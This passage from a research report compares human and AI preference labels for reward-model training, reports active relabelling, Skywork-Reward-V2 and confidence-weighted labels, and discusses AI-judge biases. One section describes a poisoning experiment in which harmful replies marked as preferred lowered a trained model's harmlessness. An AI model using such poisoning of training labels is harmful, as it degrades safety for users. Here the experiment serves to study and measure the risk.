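The team ran the rounds on a random quarter of HH-RLHF. People labelled 4% of that quarter each time, and after six rounds they had labelled 6% of the full dataset, or about 9,700 pairs. The reward model's accuracy on test pairs rose from 74.7% with GPT-4o's labels alone to 89.6%. The team then used DPO to train a small language model on each set of labels, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the replies.

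| Labels used for DPO on HH-RLHF | Win rate against the starting model |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% |
| GPT-4o, with 6% of pairs relabelled at random | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o, with 6% of pairs chosen by the method | 58.1% |
| "Human" labels for every pair | 55.7% |
| The original HH-RLHF labels | 51.0% |

The experiment simulated human labelling. Its "human" labels were the altered ones described earlier, with 25% flipped to match a reward model's ranking, so when the method asked for a human label, it got that reward model's preference. In this simulation, 6% of the human work gave a better result than all of it.

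The experiment therefore tests how little annotation one reward model needs to recover another's preferences. This is easier than recovering people's judgements, because a reward model's preferences follow patterns that another model can learn. The simulated annotators also never made mistakes by the experiment's standard. Real annotators would probably make the most mistakes on the hard pairs that the method sends them, and each mistake would count four times in training.

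With the same number of corrections, choosing the pairs by score gap worked much better than choosing them at random (second and third rows of the table). The 6% figure is not a reliable basis for planning a budget until someone repeats the test with real annotators.

On HH-RLHF, GPT-4o's labels produced no improvement over the starting model, but the original workers' labels produced almost none either. This model may have had little to learn from the replies in that dataset, whoever labelled them. On summaries, GPT-4o's labels gave a win rate of 59.2%, close to the 60.2% for the "human" labels.

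### Showing human judgements to an AI judge

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) did use human annotators for *Skywork-Reward-V2*. In a two-stage process at Skywork AI, they gathered 40 million public preference pairs and kept 26 million to train a series of reward models.

In the first stage, annotators carefully checked a small set of pairs. They had to use a search engine for factual claims and have a language model run any code. They could consult AI assistants but had to make the final decision themselves. A reward model then predicted their labels, and software found unlabelled pairs similar to those the reward model got wrong. Several language models labelled these new pairs, using similar human-labelled pairs as examples. The team repeated this eight times and collected about a million pairs.

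The second stage needed no further human work. The team kept a pair's existing label if the best reward model from the first stage agreed with it. Otherwise, they used language models to decide, again with human-labelled examples. A second reward model, trained only on human-checked pairs, provided another filter.

To find out what the people had contributed, the team repeated one round with different parts left out. Filtering the new pairs with language models alone raised the reward model's average benchmark score by only 0.1 points, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. Giving the language models relevant human examples added 0.9 points to their 0.1-point gain. The team acknowledges that the language models available in 2025 may have been the limiting factor.

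A second experiment shows that the people's working method mattered more than the fact that they were people.

| What annotators had | Gain in average benchmark score |
|---|---|
| The conversation and the two replies | 0.4 |
| Also a description of the task and what a good reply needs | 1.1 |
| Also search engines, AI assistants and the full checking rules | 3.2 |

Each row is based on a different set of pairs, and differences between the sets could account for up to 0.6 points, so the 0.4-point difference may not be a real gain. HH-RLHF's workers mostly judged under conditions like those in the first row. The annotators in the third row had AI help, so their result can't be credited to human judgement alone. That result suggests that people are worth paying when they have the time and tools to check things, and that the best human labels now involve AI too.

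### Weighting labels by confidence

Another mixed scheme uses a very small model that has learned from human labels. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, the researchers trained a small reward model on 30% of the human labels and had it label the other 70%. They then trained a larger language model on the new labels, multiplying each pair's loss by the small model's confidence:

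confidence = 2 × (P(chosen preferred to rejected) − 0.5)

A score gap of 3 gives a confidence of 0.91, while a gap of 0.4 gives 0.20. Near-ties therefore have little influence on training, and the team doesn't have to choose a cut-off for deleting them.

On HH-RLHF, the small model matched only about 64% of the workers' choices. Even so, when a 7-billion-parameter model was trained on the small model's weighted labels, an outside reward model preferred its replies to the starting model's on 75.2% of prompts, compared with 72.7% when it was trained on all the human labels. With a different pair of models, training on all the human labels did better, at 71.9% against 69.9%. The headline result, that training on 20% of the human labels can beat training on all of them, is a difference of 70.3% against 69.7%.

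The researchers also tested four SHP subreddits, on academia, baking, engineering and philosophy. The average score was 56.6% with weighted labels, 55.8% with the small model's labels unweighted, and 53.9% with the original vote-based labels. These differences are small for a single run. The judge was SteamSHP-Large, which was itself trained on Reddit votes.

Like other reward models, the small model averages out erratic choices but copies consistent mistakes. The researchers showed this copying by deliberately adding harmful replies, marked as preferred, to the small model's training data. As the share of these replies rose from 5% to 20%, the larger model's score on harmlessness prompts fell from 69.3% to 65.1%.

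The small model also did badly on unfamiliar text. When it judged fresh replies from the model in training, the score on HH-RLHF was 55.1%, compared with 85.3% for a separate, ready-made reward model. An AI labeller trained on old HH-RLHF pairs is therefore unlikely to judge a current model's replies well.

### Biases of AI judges

PaLM 2's choices depended on the order of the two summaries. When Lee and colleagues swapped them, the largest version still picked the same position on 18% of pairs, almost always the first. The smallest did so on 56%, almost always the second. Averaging the answers from both orders removes most of this bias, but those pairs end up with labels close to 50%, from which the reward model learns very little. This is the easiest of the biases to manage because larger models were less affected and swapping the order takes little extra compute.

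Style is a harder problem. RM-Bench tests whether reward models can recognise the better of two answers that differ in presentation. Skywork's earlier 27-billion-parameter reward model was right 88.9% of the time when style favoured the better answer, but 42.1% of the time, worse than chance, when style favoured the worse one. The newer project's 8-billion-parameter model scored 97.0% and 86.5%. Better data can evidently reduce this bias a great deal, though it did not remove it.

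AI judges may also prefer long replies or replies from related models. *RLTHF* asked its judge to favour concise answers, and used Claude as the judge because GPT models had supplied the labels. These precautions are sensible, but the paper did not measure how well they worked.

Such biases do more damage when a single model labels every pair, because the same preference affects all the labels. Among twenty crowdworkers, differences in taste partly cancel out. Using several unrelated models helps only where their biases differ.

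### What people are still needed for

Whether AI labels can replace human ones depends on which of Coyne's three roles, described at the start of the report, the annotators have. If they stand in for the designers, a model that follows written rules is a natural replacement, and the designers can check a sample of its work. If they provide evidence about facts or opinions, AI labels are useful to the extent that someone has compared them with those facts or opinions. If they have authority as members of the public, AI labels can't replace theirs even when the AI predicts them accurately, just as a good forecast of how people would vote can't replace the vote.

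A developer who asks a model which reply a nurse in Nairobi would prefer still has to check the answer with nurses in Nairobi. The PRISM and Community Alignment projects found wide differences in what people want, both between and within countries, and a single AI label can't show those differences. Giving the model a constitution, or written set of principles, doesn't solve this, because the principles depend on who writes them. Anthropic's researchers described their principles as fairly ad hoc and thought a wider group of stakeholders should redraft them.

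Lee and colleagues recommend treating trained human experts as the gold standard in medicine, law and employment, where a biased model could do serious harm. They based this on a judgement about risk and did not test experts against AI in those fields. The best models of 2026 are far stronger than PaLM 2 or GPT-4o and probably make fewer factual mistakes as judges, so the case for experts needs new evidence in each field.

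Developers can also measure how far an AI judge departs from human preferences by having people label a random sample of the same pairs. If the judge picks the longer reply 70% of the time and people pick it 60% of the time, the developer can adjust for the extra ten points. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) develops methods that combine a small human-labelled set with a larger AI-labelled one and work better than simply mixing the two. This kind of correction brings the AI labels closer to what people chose, including any preference people have for longer replies.

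Anthropic and Google used people to judge the trained models in their comparisons, whereas the *RLTHF* and confidence-weighting experiments used AI judges. If the labeller and the judge both favour polished answers, the trained model will appear to improve even if its answers are no better. A human check can be small, since 400 blind comparisons measure a win rate to within about five percentage points and cost roughly $270 if each takes no longer than an ordinary label.
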